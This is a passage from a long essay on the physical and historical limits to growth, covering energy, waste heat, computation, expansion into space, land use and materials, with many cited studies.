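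The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can also coordinate their use of shared resources without a central authority. Assadi recounts her example of Alanya in Turkey, where fishers in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land in similar ways for centuries.

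In a fishery like this, the members know one another, can see who is cheating and can keep outsiders away. Rival states or distant colonies may lack all of these advantages. They could pay deposits that they would lose by breaking an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it, but each side would have to trust the machines, which can be hard. In a 2015 programming contest, for example, entrants wrote inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert judges while passing fake warheads as real. The winning program did so through a hidden change in how much data it analysed.

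Competition can also reward efficiency. Lotka added that when energy is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses it most economically. Odum also expected selection to favour efficient societies once fossil fuels ran short. But this efficiency doesn't leave energy unused. If a habitat supplies 100 units of energy a year, it can support 50 animals of a species that needs two units each, or 100 of a species that needs one. The more efficient species may win, but it still uses all 100 units. If a new source of energy appears, the advantage shifts back to whoever taps it first.

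Selection would favour restraint if expansion tended to destroy those who attempted it. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations would not long survive their own weapons, which would leave the galaxy to peaceful ones. This argument requires aggressive civilizations to destroy themselves before they spread. Wright and colleagues reply that expansion can continue as long as colonies usually launch successful ships more often than they die out. A colony that founded a new colony every 10,000 years and collapsed after 50,000 would have founded about five.

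## Physical limits on growth and on efficiency

Competition may reward expansion, but no competitor can use more energy and matter than it can reach, or run its machines more efficiently than physics allows. If growth is steady, the time until it meets a limit is

t = ln(limit / present use) / ln(1 + g)

where g is the annual growth rate. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, started from 17 terawatts and assumed growth of 2 percent a year. Humanity would then use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth in 466 years and the Milky Way's whole output in 2,729.

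Because the formula contains a logarithm, finding more energy delays the limit only slightly. At 2 percent growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so a second Sun would allow only 35 more years of growth. The growth rate has a far larger effect on the time left. The table shows the years until each limit, calculated with the equations in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

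| Limit | 1% growth | 2% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 450 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to the boiling point of water | 1,000 | 500 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 1,000 | 150 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,530 | 200 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 4,360 | 2,080 | 240 |

The 15 percent column applies the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use to all of humanity's energy use. AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting the calculation from that amount would add about 40 years to each figure. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect rising electricity prices to slow the growth.

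The projected dates of crises caused by growth depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed growth of 7 percent a year, as in Western economies at the time, and calculated that waste heat would warm Earth by 1°C by about 2050. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) repeated his work with worldwide rates of 2 to 2.6 percent, and most of the crises he had projected moved to the 2300s or later.

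### Waste heat on a planet

A planet's temperature settles where the heat it gains equals the heat it radiates. *Waste Heat and Habitability*, by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, writes this balance as

S(1 − A) / 4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share reflected, about 0.3. Dividing by 4 spreads the light over the whole globe. Q is the heat from human energy use, T the surface temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant, and τ a measure of how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. If T₀ is the temperature without human heat, the warming is

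ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1]

Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, which warms Earth by roughly 0.01°C. Human-emitted greenhouse gases have nearly 70 times that effect. But if this heat grew by 2 percent a year, it would reach 42 watts per square metre in about 350 years and warm the planet by 12°C. Mullan and Haqq-Misra treat 12°C as roughly the most warming that people could survive across the planet as a whole. At 1 percent annual growth, Balbi and Lingam expect an Earth-like planet to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

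Their model is simple and probably understates the warming somewhat. For heat emissions projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36°C of warming, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54°C. An error of that size would shift the dates by only a few decades.

More efficient machines don't remove the limit, since the energy they use still ends up as heat. They provide more services for the same heat, but if demand for services grows by 2 percent a year, that growth will offset a tenfold gain in efficiency in 116 years.

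Solar power adds less heat than fusion would because much of the light falling on a panel would have warmed Earth anyway. The panel adds heat only from light that the ground and clouds would otherwise have reflected. In this model, a panel that reflects 10 percent of the light and turns 20 percent of the rest into electricity adds about 1.1 watts of heat per watt of electricity, while a fusion plant that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 3 watts. But Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that at present growth rates, solar collectors would have to cover an unreasonably large part of the planet by about 2400.

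These limits apply to a planet, and a civilization could move its industry elsewhere. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* suggests an uninhabited "service world", such as Mercury. Waste heat is therefore a reason to limit energy use on Earth, but also a reason for those who want more energy to expand into space.

### The light cage

Expansion into space has its own limit. If stars are spread evenly, the energy available within a distance R grows as R³. To increase the supply by a fraction r each year, a civilization must extend R by r/3 each year, so its frontier moves at a speed of rR/3. That speed reaches the speed of light, c, when

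R = 3c / r

Colin McInnes described this limit in 2002 and called it the light cage. At 1 percent growth, its radius is 300 light-years, and by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures a region that size has about 440,000 times the Sun's output. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reports that McInnes's civilization takes 8,000 years to reach that radius. The table's figure is 4,360 years because Nachtrieb and Smith start from humanity's energy use, whereas McInnes starts from a sphere the size of Earth. For slower ships, Wiley gives a radius of 15 light-years, which corresponds to a ship speed of one-twentieth the speed of light.

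Beyond the cage, a frontier moving at light speed increases the supply only as the cube of time, so the growth rate falls to 0.1 percent a year at 3,000 light-years and 0.01 percent at 30,000. According to Wright and colleagues, McInnes expected a civilization that reached the cage either to collapse or to agree on a limit to growth. It also seems possible that the inner colonies could stop growing as they ran short of resources, while settlers at the frontier carried on. Total use could then keep rising for a very long time, even though the light cage rules out a constant growth rate.

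Wiley argues that interstellar travel would barely relieve population growth at home, so a civilization's population would have to level off before it began to settle other stars. Humanity's population may level off anyway. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) cites a projection that it will peak at 10 billion around 2080.

### Wider reach without much more power

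A society can spread through space without using much more energy, as in the "Golden Age" scenario of *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. In another of the paper's ten scenarios, people spread only as far as the asteroid belt but use ten times as much energy as in the Golden Age. All ten societies use far less energy than the starlight available in their regions, perhaps partly because every scenario assumes recognizable humans and a surviving biosphere on Earth.

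Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, estimate how much energy a prosperous population would need. They start from 75 gigajoules per person a year, the level at which one analysis found that well-being may peak. Ten billion people would need 750 exajoules a year, a quarter more than the world uses now, and solar panels on 3 percent of Earth's land could supply it. Thirty billion would need 2,250 exajoules. The sunlight that reaches Earth each year carries about 5 million exajoules, more than 2,000 times what thirty billion people would need.

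Kopparapu and colleagues conclude that a civilization might never need a Dyson sphere. That is persuasive if energy is mainly for people's homes, food, transport and health. But the 75 gigajoules is based on how people live today, and it doesn't limit what they, or other agents, might want to do with cheap energy. Computation is the most obvious use with no natural stopping point, so the limits on its efficiency matter a great deal.

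### The least energy a computation needs

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 what it costs to erase a bit. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The bit had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat E released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by E/T, so the computer must release at least

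E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, it is one hundredth of that. Refrigerating a computer to 3 kelvin on Earth wouldn't reduce the total energy used, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 3 kelvin and release it at 300. To use less energy overall, the computer has to be somewhere cold enough to radiate its heat away directly.

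Today's chips use far more energy than the physical minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. But an operation involves many bits, and if it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. If computation grew by 2 percent a year, efficiency gains could offset that growth for about 630 years before chips reached the minimum.

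Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which input produced it. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes how Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can avoid such steps. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to the original state. In principle, only preparing the input and recording the answer have to use energy.

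In practice, a reversible computer would also need energy to correct errors and to overcome a kind of friction. The friction loss per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so a machine running at half speed loses half as much energy per step. Two machines at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed using half the total power, and 100 machines at a hundredth of the speed can do it using a hundredth of the power. An agent with enough matter and time can therefore save a lot of energy. Engineers have made some progress towards building reversible machines, but *Back to the Future* (2018) says the idea of using them for all computing has long "languished in the academic backwaters".

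### Would efficient minds stop expanding?

Suppose an agent's goal requires 10⁴⁰ bit erasures. At 240,000 times Landauer's minimum, this would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 11,500 years. At the minimum, it would take as much as humanity uses in 17 days, so the agent would have much less reason to expand. But an agent that wanted as much computation as possible would value each joule more as it became more efficient, like the paperclip maximizer with its steel. Once it reached the limit, it could get more computation only with more energy, more matter, colder surroundings or more time.

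The futurist John Smart expects efficiency to draw every advanced civilization away from outer space. *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that a universal process of development leads them into "inner space". Messerly's *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”* (2016) describes this as ever denser, smaller and more efficient forms of computing. The proposed end point resembles a black hole. In Centauri Dreams' *the goodness of the universe* (2021), Smart adds that such places might put civilizations in contact with one another, an idea he credits to speculation by a few astrophysicists.

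Compact computers have an advantage because signals cross them sooner. At light speed, a signal takes about 3 nanoseconds to cross a one-metre machine and 43 milliseconds to cross one the size of Earth. This is a good reason to make each mind small, but it doesn't limit the number of minds. A civilization that valued computation without limit could build a dense computer at every star. Smart compares the development of civilizations to that of identical twins, which end up alike in many ways, but twins share genes and civilizations have no comparable shared programme. Civilizations are all subject to the same laws of physics, which make compactness useful when speed matters but don't make it useful to ignore distant stars.

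Wong and Bartlett don't rely on efficiency to end expansion. They expect growth to end in either burnout or a deliberate turn to stability, and base this on an equation for the growth of cities:

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

N is population, a and b are constants, and β is about 1.2 for some measures of city life. If β is above 1, N becomes infinite in a finite time unless an innovation changes the equation first. Each innovation has to come sooner than the last. With β at 1.2, a tenfold increase in population shortens the time between innovations by 37 percent. Burnout happens when a society can no longer innovate quickly enough.

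Landauer's limit supports part of this argument, because gains in computing efficiency can't prevent a growing society from collapsing forever. But slower growth need not mean collapse. Von Hoerner used a similar equation, with β equal to 2, and calculated that world population would become infinite in 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that this trend implied about 25 billion people by 2018, when the actual population was 7.5 billion. Birth rates had fallen as living conditions and education improved, without a collapse or a worldwide decision to stop growing. The pattern is uneven even among cities. Jackson and Criado-Perez cite an average β of 0.87 for crime in India, although it is above 1 in the United States.

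Wong and Bartlett point to the recovery of the ozone layer, the ban on commercial whaling, and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000 as signs that people can deliberately change course. In each case people limited a particular harm, which is much easier than limiting energy or resource use as a whole. The Pacific island of Tikopia is a closer precedent. Dutil and Dumas describe how its inhabitants held their population near 1,300 and replaced slash-and-burn farming with sustainable methods. They limited their population partly through infanticide and a rule that only first-born sons could have children.

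### Waiting for a colder universe

If computation takes less energy in colder surroundings, a civilization might save its energy until the universe cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and as the universe expands it will cool to about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule would then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The mass-energy of Earth could then power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

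Sandberg and colleagues think the practical gain may be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum effects rather than heat cause most errors, so a civilization might start computing after about 270 billion years, for a gain of some 300 million times. It would also have to be extremely patient, because if it discounted the future by more than about 5 billionths of a percent a year, it would not wait 1.4 trillion years even for the full 10³⁰-fold gain. The researchers answer that a civilization could pause its minds, so the wait would seem to pass in an instant.

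Aestivation postpones the use of resources but involves little restraint in claiming them. The civilization first spreads out to secure raw materials, then guards them against rivals while it sleeps. In a footnote, Sandberg and colleagues mention civilizations with bounded goals that might stay at home and wait with what they have. Those civilizations would leave most of the universe to others because their goals are limited, not because the universe is cooling.

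Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the thermodynamic case for waiting. They argue that a computer doesn't have to release its entropy into the background radiation, because any system not yet in equilibrium can absorb it. For example, an ideal engine could run between two bodies, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, that each need one joule to warm by one kelvin. It could power about 4.7 × 10²² bit erasures before both bodies reached 250 kelvin, with all the entropy going into the bodies. As long as the bodies are well insulated, waiting a trillion years would not change that number.

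The universe is full of such differences, so a civilization with reversible machines would gain nothing by waiting until it had taken control of all accessible matter and used it up. Bennett and colleagues also find another reason to expand. A civilization could use otherwise worthless matter to build containers that trap some of today's background radiation. As the universe cooled, the temperature difference between older and newer containers could power more computation.

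The argument seems right about the universe as it is now, though it relies on near-perfect machines and leaves out much of cosmology. It removes a reason for maximizers to delay using energy, but it doesn't affect an agent that already has enough.

### The Sun as building material

Reversible computing could also make energy less important as a fuel and matter more important as a material for computers. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) by Jessica Taylor starts from this idea. She cites a limit from the physicist Seth Lloyd: the maximum number of operations a computer can perform each second is proportional to its total energy, including the energy in its mass. One kilogram could in theory perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and Taylor thinks advanced AI will probably turn at least half of it into machines,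 fuel and other infrastructure within 10,000 years.

Over its lifetime, the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light, which is all a Dyson sphere would capture. An agent that could use the rest of that mass would have little reason to settle for sunlight, however efficient its computers were.

Taylor expects the Sun to be dismantled whether or not the agents involved cooperate. Rivals would want more computers to gain an advantage over one another. A united civilization might be more careful about irreversible steps, but she argues that it could still go ahead because it could later convert the machines into other machines. This would keep many options open, although the civilization could not restore the Sun.

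Her main reason for wanting so much computation is to develop technology quickly, but she also expects progress to slow once the easier discoveries have been made. A united civilization would then need some other use for a star's worth of computers. It would have one if it valued computation for its own sake, but if it wanted only good technology, the Earth or a few asteroids might provide enough computing.

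A civilization that took the Sun apart could keep Earth lit using an even smaller share of its resources than it would lose by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere. If it could turn matter into light efficiently, supplying Earth with today's level of sunlight for ten billion years would take about three parts in ten trillion of the Sun's mass.

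## From foraging to industry: food energy, land and materials

Humanity is still far from these physical limits, but it has been growing more capable for a long time. The earliest evidence comes from comparing people with other animals.

### Brains, bodies and the cost of food

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. An animal with more neurons therefore has to find more food or save energy elsewhere in its body.

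Humans use more energy than other apes. As Lewis reports in *Study*, in 2016 the anthropologist Herman Pontzer and colleagues compared the energy use of 141 people with that of 27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans. Their method uses water labelled with heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, while the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide, so researchers can use the difference to calculate how much carbon dioxide the body has made and, from that, how much energy it has burned. After adjustment for body size and activity, humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

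Researchers disagree about how much energy other primates use compared with mammals in general. Hunter College's *Primates* describes earlier work by Pontzer's group in which primates, including humans, burned only half the calories expected of a mammal their size. In *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (2024), Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues corrected for body composition, climate and ancestry as well as size. They found that other primates use about as much energy as expected and humans use far more.

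Neither result isolates the effect of intelligence. Humans also have more body fat than other apes, reproduce faster and live longer, all of which takes energy. Because apes share much of their ancestry, comparing five or six species provides fewer independent tests than the number of species suggests. Even for primates as a whole, *The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines* found daily energy data for only 18 species. Orangutans are hard to fit to any simple rule because they have large brains but, Research Features reports, use less energy for their size than any other mammal studied except tree sloths.

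Human food-getting shows more directly what a species does with greater skill. *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies* (Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021) compared wild apes with the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia. Hadza men used about 709 kilocalories a day getting food and Tsimane men about 603, while male apes used between 152 and 293. People got roughly 5 to 16 kilocalories of food for each one they used, no better than the apes' 8 to 16. Kraft and colleagues had expected people to get food with less energy, since people walk more economically and have better tools.

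People instead saved time on getting food, which takes apes seven to eight hours a day. In a wider sample of 14 foraging and 22 small-scale farming societies, foragers averaged 4.5 hours and farmers 4.1. The farmers produced about 7,500 kilocalories a day and the foragers about 3,100. Since the two groups are equally intelligent, that difference must come from technology, environment and custom.

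Walking is an early example of backfire. Chimpanzees travel about 2.5 kilometres a day, which would take a 50-kilogram animal about 130 kilocalories. With a human gait, the same distance would take about 50. But Hadza men walk about 14 kilometres a day, which takes about 270 kilocalories, so they use about twice as much energy on walking despite their more efficient gait. The gait can't be the only cause, since longer trips also had to bring back enough meat, honey or roots to be worthwhile. Kraft and colleagues conclude that humans put most of their efficiency gains into more intensive foraging. Their figures leave out firewood and any energy people save by digesting cooked food.

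The body's demand for energy is limited, however. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2012) found in *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* that the Hadza burn about as much energy a day as people in Western countries. EnvJustice (2012) similarly notes that a person who earns five times as much as another does not eat five times as many calories. Demand for food energy is nearly satiable, at about 3.65 gigajoules per person a year. Almost all further growth in energy use per person has come from energy used outside the body.

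### Energy per person and the number of people

Smil (2004) writes that human muscles and inefficient fires limited the energy people could control in prehistory. Farmers raised this limit by clearing land and keeping animals, and industrial societies raised it again with fossil fuels. *A sociometabolic reading of the Anthropocene* (Fischer-Kowalski, Krausmann and Pallua, 2014) estimates how much energy each way of life requires. Its totals include food, animal feed and timber as well as fuel, so they are higher than those in ordinary energy statistics.

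| Way of life | Gigajoules per person a year | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 11 | food and firewood |
| Farming | 45 to 75 | the same, plus feed for animals and timber |
| Industrial, developing economies in 2010 | about 145 | the same, plus 99 from fossil fuels, hydropower and nuclear power |
| Industrial, richest countries in 1980 | about 325 | the same, but 280 from modern sources |

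The figures for foragers and early farmers are rough, and those for farming societies vary widely with the number of livestock. Some herding peoples use several hundred gigajoules per person, nearly all of it as grass for their animals.

Total energy use also depends on the number of people. Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues estimate that it grew 4.8-fold between AD 1 and 1500 while population grew 2.4-fold, so energy use per person doubled. They argue that better farming methods led mainly to larger populations, because children could help with the work and were easier to raise in settled communities. Under their assumptions, energy use per person began to fall slowly after 1500. A farming society could therefore become more capable and use more energy in total without its members becoming any richer.

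The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C.* estimates that world energy use grew 16-fold over the 20th century and energy use per person grew four- to fivefold, so population growth and greater use per person contributed about equally. In industrial societies, technical progress made people richer, while birth rates fell below replacement level. Much of the world's population growth came from farming regions, where imported medicine and food had reduced the death rate.

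Growth in energy use per person in the richest countries slowed in the 1970s, and use per person has declined slightly since 1980. People there may have most of the energy they want, but the change began with the oil price shock of the early 1970s, and figures for energy used within a country omit the energy used abroad to make its imports. World energy use kept growing as more people adopted an industrial way of life.

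A society can also use one resource more efficiently by using more of another. As European farming industrialized, it became much more efficient in its use of land and labour but less efficient in its use of energy. *The Social Metabolism of European Industrialization* (Krausmann, 2013) reports that Austrian farms produced 5 to 10 joules of output for each joule invested in the 19th century, but less than one by the 1970s. Over the two decades after the Second World War, yields per hectare in Europe tripled and the farm workforce shrank by more than 80 percent, because machines and fertilizer had replaced labour and land.

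### The loss of large animals

Foragers harmed their surroundings even though they used little energy. Our World in Data reports that more than 178 species of mammals heavier than 44 kilograms died out between 52,000 and 9,000 BCE. Africa, where people had evolved, lost 21 percent of its large mammals, the smallest share of any continent. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* finds that in places no earlier human species had reached, the well-dated extinctions always came around or after the time *Homo sapiens* arrived.

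The species that survived also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 living species to reconstruct their past numbers and found declines in 91 percent of them. The timing of these declines fitted human expansion better than changes in climate. The study estimates that the total mass of large animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years.

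Climate also contributed to extinctions in some places. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025) attributes the first losses of large animals in the driest areas to a drying climate, and those in wetter areas to the arrival of farmers and herders. The spread of farming and herding then wiped out the remaining large animals across the island.

Fischer-Kowalski and colleagues estimate that the world's foragers never numbered more than about 90 million. At 11 gigajoules each, they would have used about one exajoule a year, or a six-hundredth of the world's energy supply today. That small amount of energy was enough to transform the animal life of whole continents. We can't tell whether any hunters saw the losses coming. Even if they did, a band that spared a herd could not have stopped the next band from killing it.

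### The human share of plant growth

*Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) measures land use by the share of potential plant growth that people use or prevent. The potential is what would grow each year if nobody used the land. The human share is what people harvest or burn, plus the growth lost because fields and towns are less productive than the vegetation they replaced. This share rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005. Other estimates, which define the share differently, reach a third or more.

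The increase can be divided into three factors, whose product is the total:

| Factor, 1910 to 2005 | Change |
|---|---|
| Population | × 3.7 |
| Economic output per person | × 4.7 |
| Plant growth taken per dollar of output | × 0.12 |
| Total plant growth taken | × 2.1 |

Krausmann and colleagues attribute most of the eightfold fall in the third factor to economies in which food and timber made up a shrinking part of output, so the fall doesn't mean that people became eight times as efficient. Banking, for example, adds to output without requiring more farmland. Technology had a smaller effect, which is easier to see in physical terms. In the first half of the century, each tonne of plants that people harvested took about 2.1 tonnes out of potential growth, and by 2005 it took 1.6. Higher crop yields account for most of this improvement.

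The harvest grew roughly in line with population. People ate more and used more timber, but they burned less wood, and tractors replaced draft animals, which had needed feed. Before 1950, these animals took 15 to 20 percent of the farmland and plant harvest in Austria. Fossil fuels made both changes possible, so part of the land was saved by using coal and oil instead.

Trends also differed by region. In the Western industrial countries the share rose from 18 to 23 percent and has been stable since the 1980s. These countries were large exporters of farm products, so moving production abroad is unlikely to fully explain the stability. In the former Soviet Union and eastern Europe the share fell from 22 to 16 percent after 1990 because the farming system collapsed. In Asia, Africa and Latin America it doubled or tripled.

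Krausmann and colleagues expect the human share to reach only 27 to 29 percent by 2050 if past trends continue. Growing crops and wood for energy on a very large scale could raise it to 44 percent, even with further gains in efficiency. People could burn far more plants than they can eat, so using plants for energy could cancel out the effect of food demand levelling off.

### Did higher yields spare land?

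Cropland nearly doubled between 1910 and 2005, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, while population almost quadrupled. Higher yields helped feed more people from each field. It is harder to establish whether they reduced the area farmed or only slowed its growth.

In *Agricultural intensification and changes in cultivated areas, 1970–2005*, Rudel, Schneider and colleagues (2009) looked for countries where yields rose and cropland shrank. They found few, mainly countries that imported grain and paid farmers to take land out of use. Such comparisons can't show how much land people would have farmed if yields had not risen. In *Technology Spillovers and Land Use Change*, Villoria (2019) addressed that problem by including the effect of each country's productivity on its trading partners. He found that productivity growth saved cropland worldwide, though not necessarily in the country where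 it occurred. Both results fit the theory that a single region faces more elastic demand than the world does.

Ausubel, Wernick and Waggoner (2013) predicted in *Peak Farmland and the Prospect for Land Sparing* that the world's cropland had peaked and would shrink by about 10 percent by 2060. They expected yields to keep rising while population growth slowed and diets changed less than incomes. But Potapov, Turubanova and colleagues (2021) found from satellite images that cropland grew by 9 percent between 2003 and 2019, with about half of the new fields replacing natural vegetation. Pasture shrank over a similar period, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that total farmland fell by about 2 percent between 2000 and 2021. Total farmland may therefore have peaked while cropland kept growing, although abandoned dry pasture in one country doesn't replace rainforest cleared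 in another.

Forests have grown back in much of Europe and in several Asian and Latin American countries, but some of that regrowth depends on clearing elsewhere. Kastner, Erb and Haberl (2015), in *Global Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production for Biomass Consumption*, warn that European limits on farming, or European demand for bioenergy, might contribute to deforestation in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. In *Forest transitions, trade, and the global displacement of land use*, Meyfroidt, Rudel and Lambin (2010) measured this displacement for developing countries whose forests had recently begun to expand. The land these countries used abroad, minus the land they used at home for exports, offset 22 percent of their forest gain over the study period, rising to 52 percent in the last five years.

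### Materials

A person can eat only so much food, but the body sets no similar limit on the use of minerals. Krausmann reports that people in agrarian Austria and Britain each used five to six tonnes of materials a year, 80 to 90 percent of which came from plants. Industrial societies use three to five times as much per person as advanced agrarian ones did. Because they are also more densely populated, they use 10 to 30 times as much per hectare. According to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, the mass of everything people have made exceeded the mass of all living things for the first time in 2020.

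New materials did not always replace old ones. Industrial countries switched from firewood to coal and oil, but Krausmann finds that demand for paper and timber more than made up for the wood that people no longer burned. Total use of plant material is now higher than it ever was in agrarian societies.

The UN International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* estimates that the world extracted about 30 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and 107 billion in 2024. Population grew 2.2-fold over that period, so extraction per person rose about 1.6-fold. The panel expects that, without new policies, extraction will be 60 percent higher in 2060 than in 2020. People in high-income countries use about six times as much material as people in low-income ones. Much of the recent growth has come from middle-income countries building roads, housing and power stations. Some of that demand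 could fall once these are built, though countries will still have to maintain and replace them.

Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies in *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions*. They found that relative decoupling of materials from economic output was common, but absolute decoupling, in which use falls while the economy grows, was rare. Some countries had achieved absolute decoupling for carbon emissions, though mostly over short periods and often without counting the emissions from making their imports. An earlier essay by Haberl, Fischer-Kowalski and Krausmann (2009) questioned whether more efficient production would be enough to make resource use sustainable.

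Magee and Devezas (2017) set out a more direct test in *A simple extension of dematerialization theory*. They reasoned that technical progress reduces the total use of a material only if demand for the product grows more slowly than the amount needed per unit falls. None of the 57 materials and products they examined met that condition, not even silicon for computer chips, where technical progress has been extremely fast. They found a few materials whose use had fallen for other reasons. Asbestos and thallium, for example, declined because they are poisonous and governments restricted them.

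Andrew McAfee is more hopeful in *More from Less* (2019), where he argues that the United States now uses less of most metals, and less timber and fertilizer, while its economy continues to grow. He attributes this to competition, which gives companies a reason to save on materials, and to computers and other technologies, which help them do it. For example, manufacturers have made aluminium cans much lighter than the early versions.

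Critics reply that McAfee's figures include imported raw metal but not the metal in imported cars and appliances, or the ore and fuel that foreign factories used to make them. *The material footprint of nations* (Wiedmann, Schandl and colleagues, 2015) assigns all the materials behind a product to the country that finally consumes it. On this basis, rich countries had achieved much less decoupling than domestic figures suggested, and in some cases none. Across countries, a 10 percent higher income went with a material footprint about 6 percent larger. McAfee answers that imports of manufactured goods are too small compared with the American economy to explain the decline. That may be true of some metals, but global material use, which trade between countries doesn't affect as a measure, is still rising.

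The American figures suggest that a rich population's demand for particular materials can level off, which makes endless growth in demand for each one less likely. But they don't show that a rich society stops finding uses for materials in general.

### Restraint that people chose

In most of these cases, people used less because of prices, substitutes or satisfied wants, but they have also agreed to leave some resources alone. Protected areas now cover about 17 percent of the world's land and 8 percent of its seas, and governments agreed in 2022 to aim for 30 percent of each by 2030. Not all of this is selective use, because some of the land would probably have been left alone without protection. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) found that countries tend to place protected areas on high, steep or remote land that farmers would be unlikely to clear.

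The ban on commercial whaling had a similar advantage. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the 20th century. By the time the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium in 1982, many populations had collapsed, and vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced most uses of whale oil. The ban still took years of public campaigning, and the United States threatened to keep whaling nations out of its fishing grounds. Norway formally objected and continues to hunt, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Governments acted only after the industry had lost most of its value, but they have kept the ban in place as several species, including many humpback populations, have recovered strongly.

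In Antarctica, governments banned mining before there was an industry to oppose the ban. During the 1980s they negotiated a treaty that would have allowed mining under certain conditions. Australia and France then refused to support it, and in 1991 the members of the Antarctic Treaty agreed to ban mining instead. No company had found a deposit there worth exploiting, so the members gave up little by agreeing. The ban would be harder to keep if new technology made Antarctic mining profitable, which has not happened yet.

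Leaving forest uncleared cost more in the Brazilian Amazon, where cleared land can be valuable. Annual clearing fell by about 80 percent between 2004 and 2012, while the country's soybean harvest grew. The government created reserves, restricted credit to farms that broke the law, and used satellites to direct inspectors to new clearings. Major traders also agreed not to buy soybeans from recently deforested land. After enforcement weakened, clearing rose to nearly three times its 2012 level by 2021, even though the satellites were still working. A new government strengthened enforcement after taking office in 2023, and by 2025 clearing was about half its 2022 level.

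## Energy and computing: what happened when efficiency rose

It is hard to say how much efficiency alone affected the use of land and materials, because population, incomes and trade changed along with technology. Researchers can study energy services more closely, because they can sometimes trace the price of a single service and the amount people bought over centuries. One of the best such records covers artificial light in Britain.

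### Light in Britain since 1800

Light is easy to compare across technologies because it has a natural unit, the lumen, which measures how much light a source gives off. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour, whether it comes from a candle, a gas lamp or an LED.

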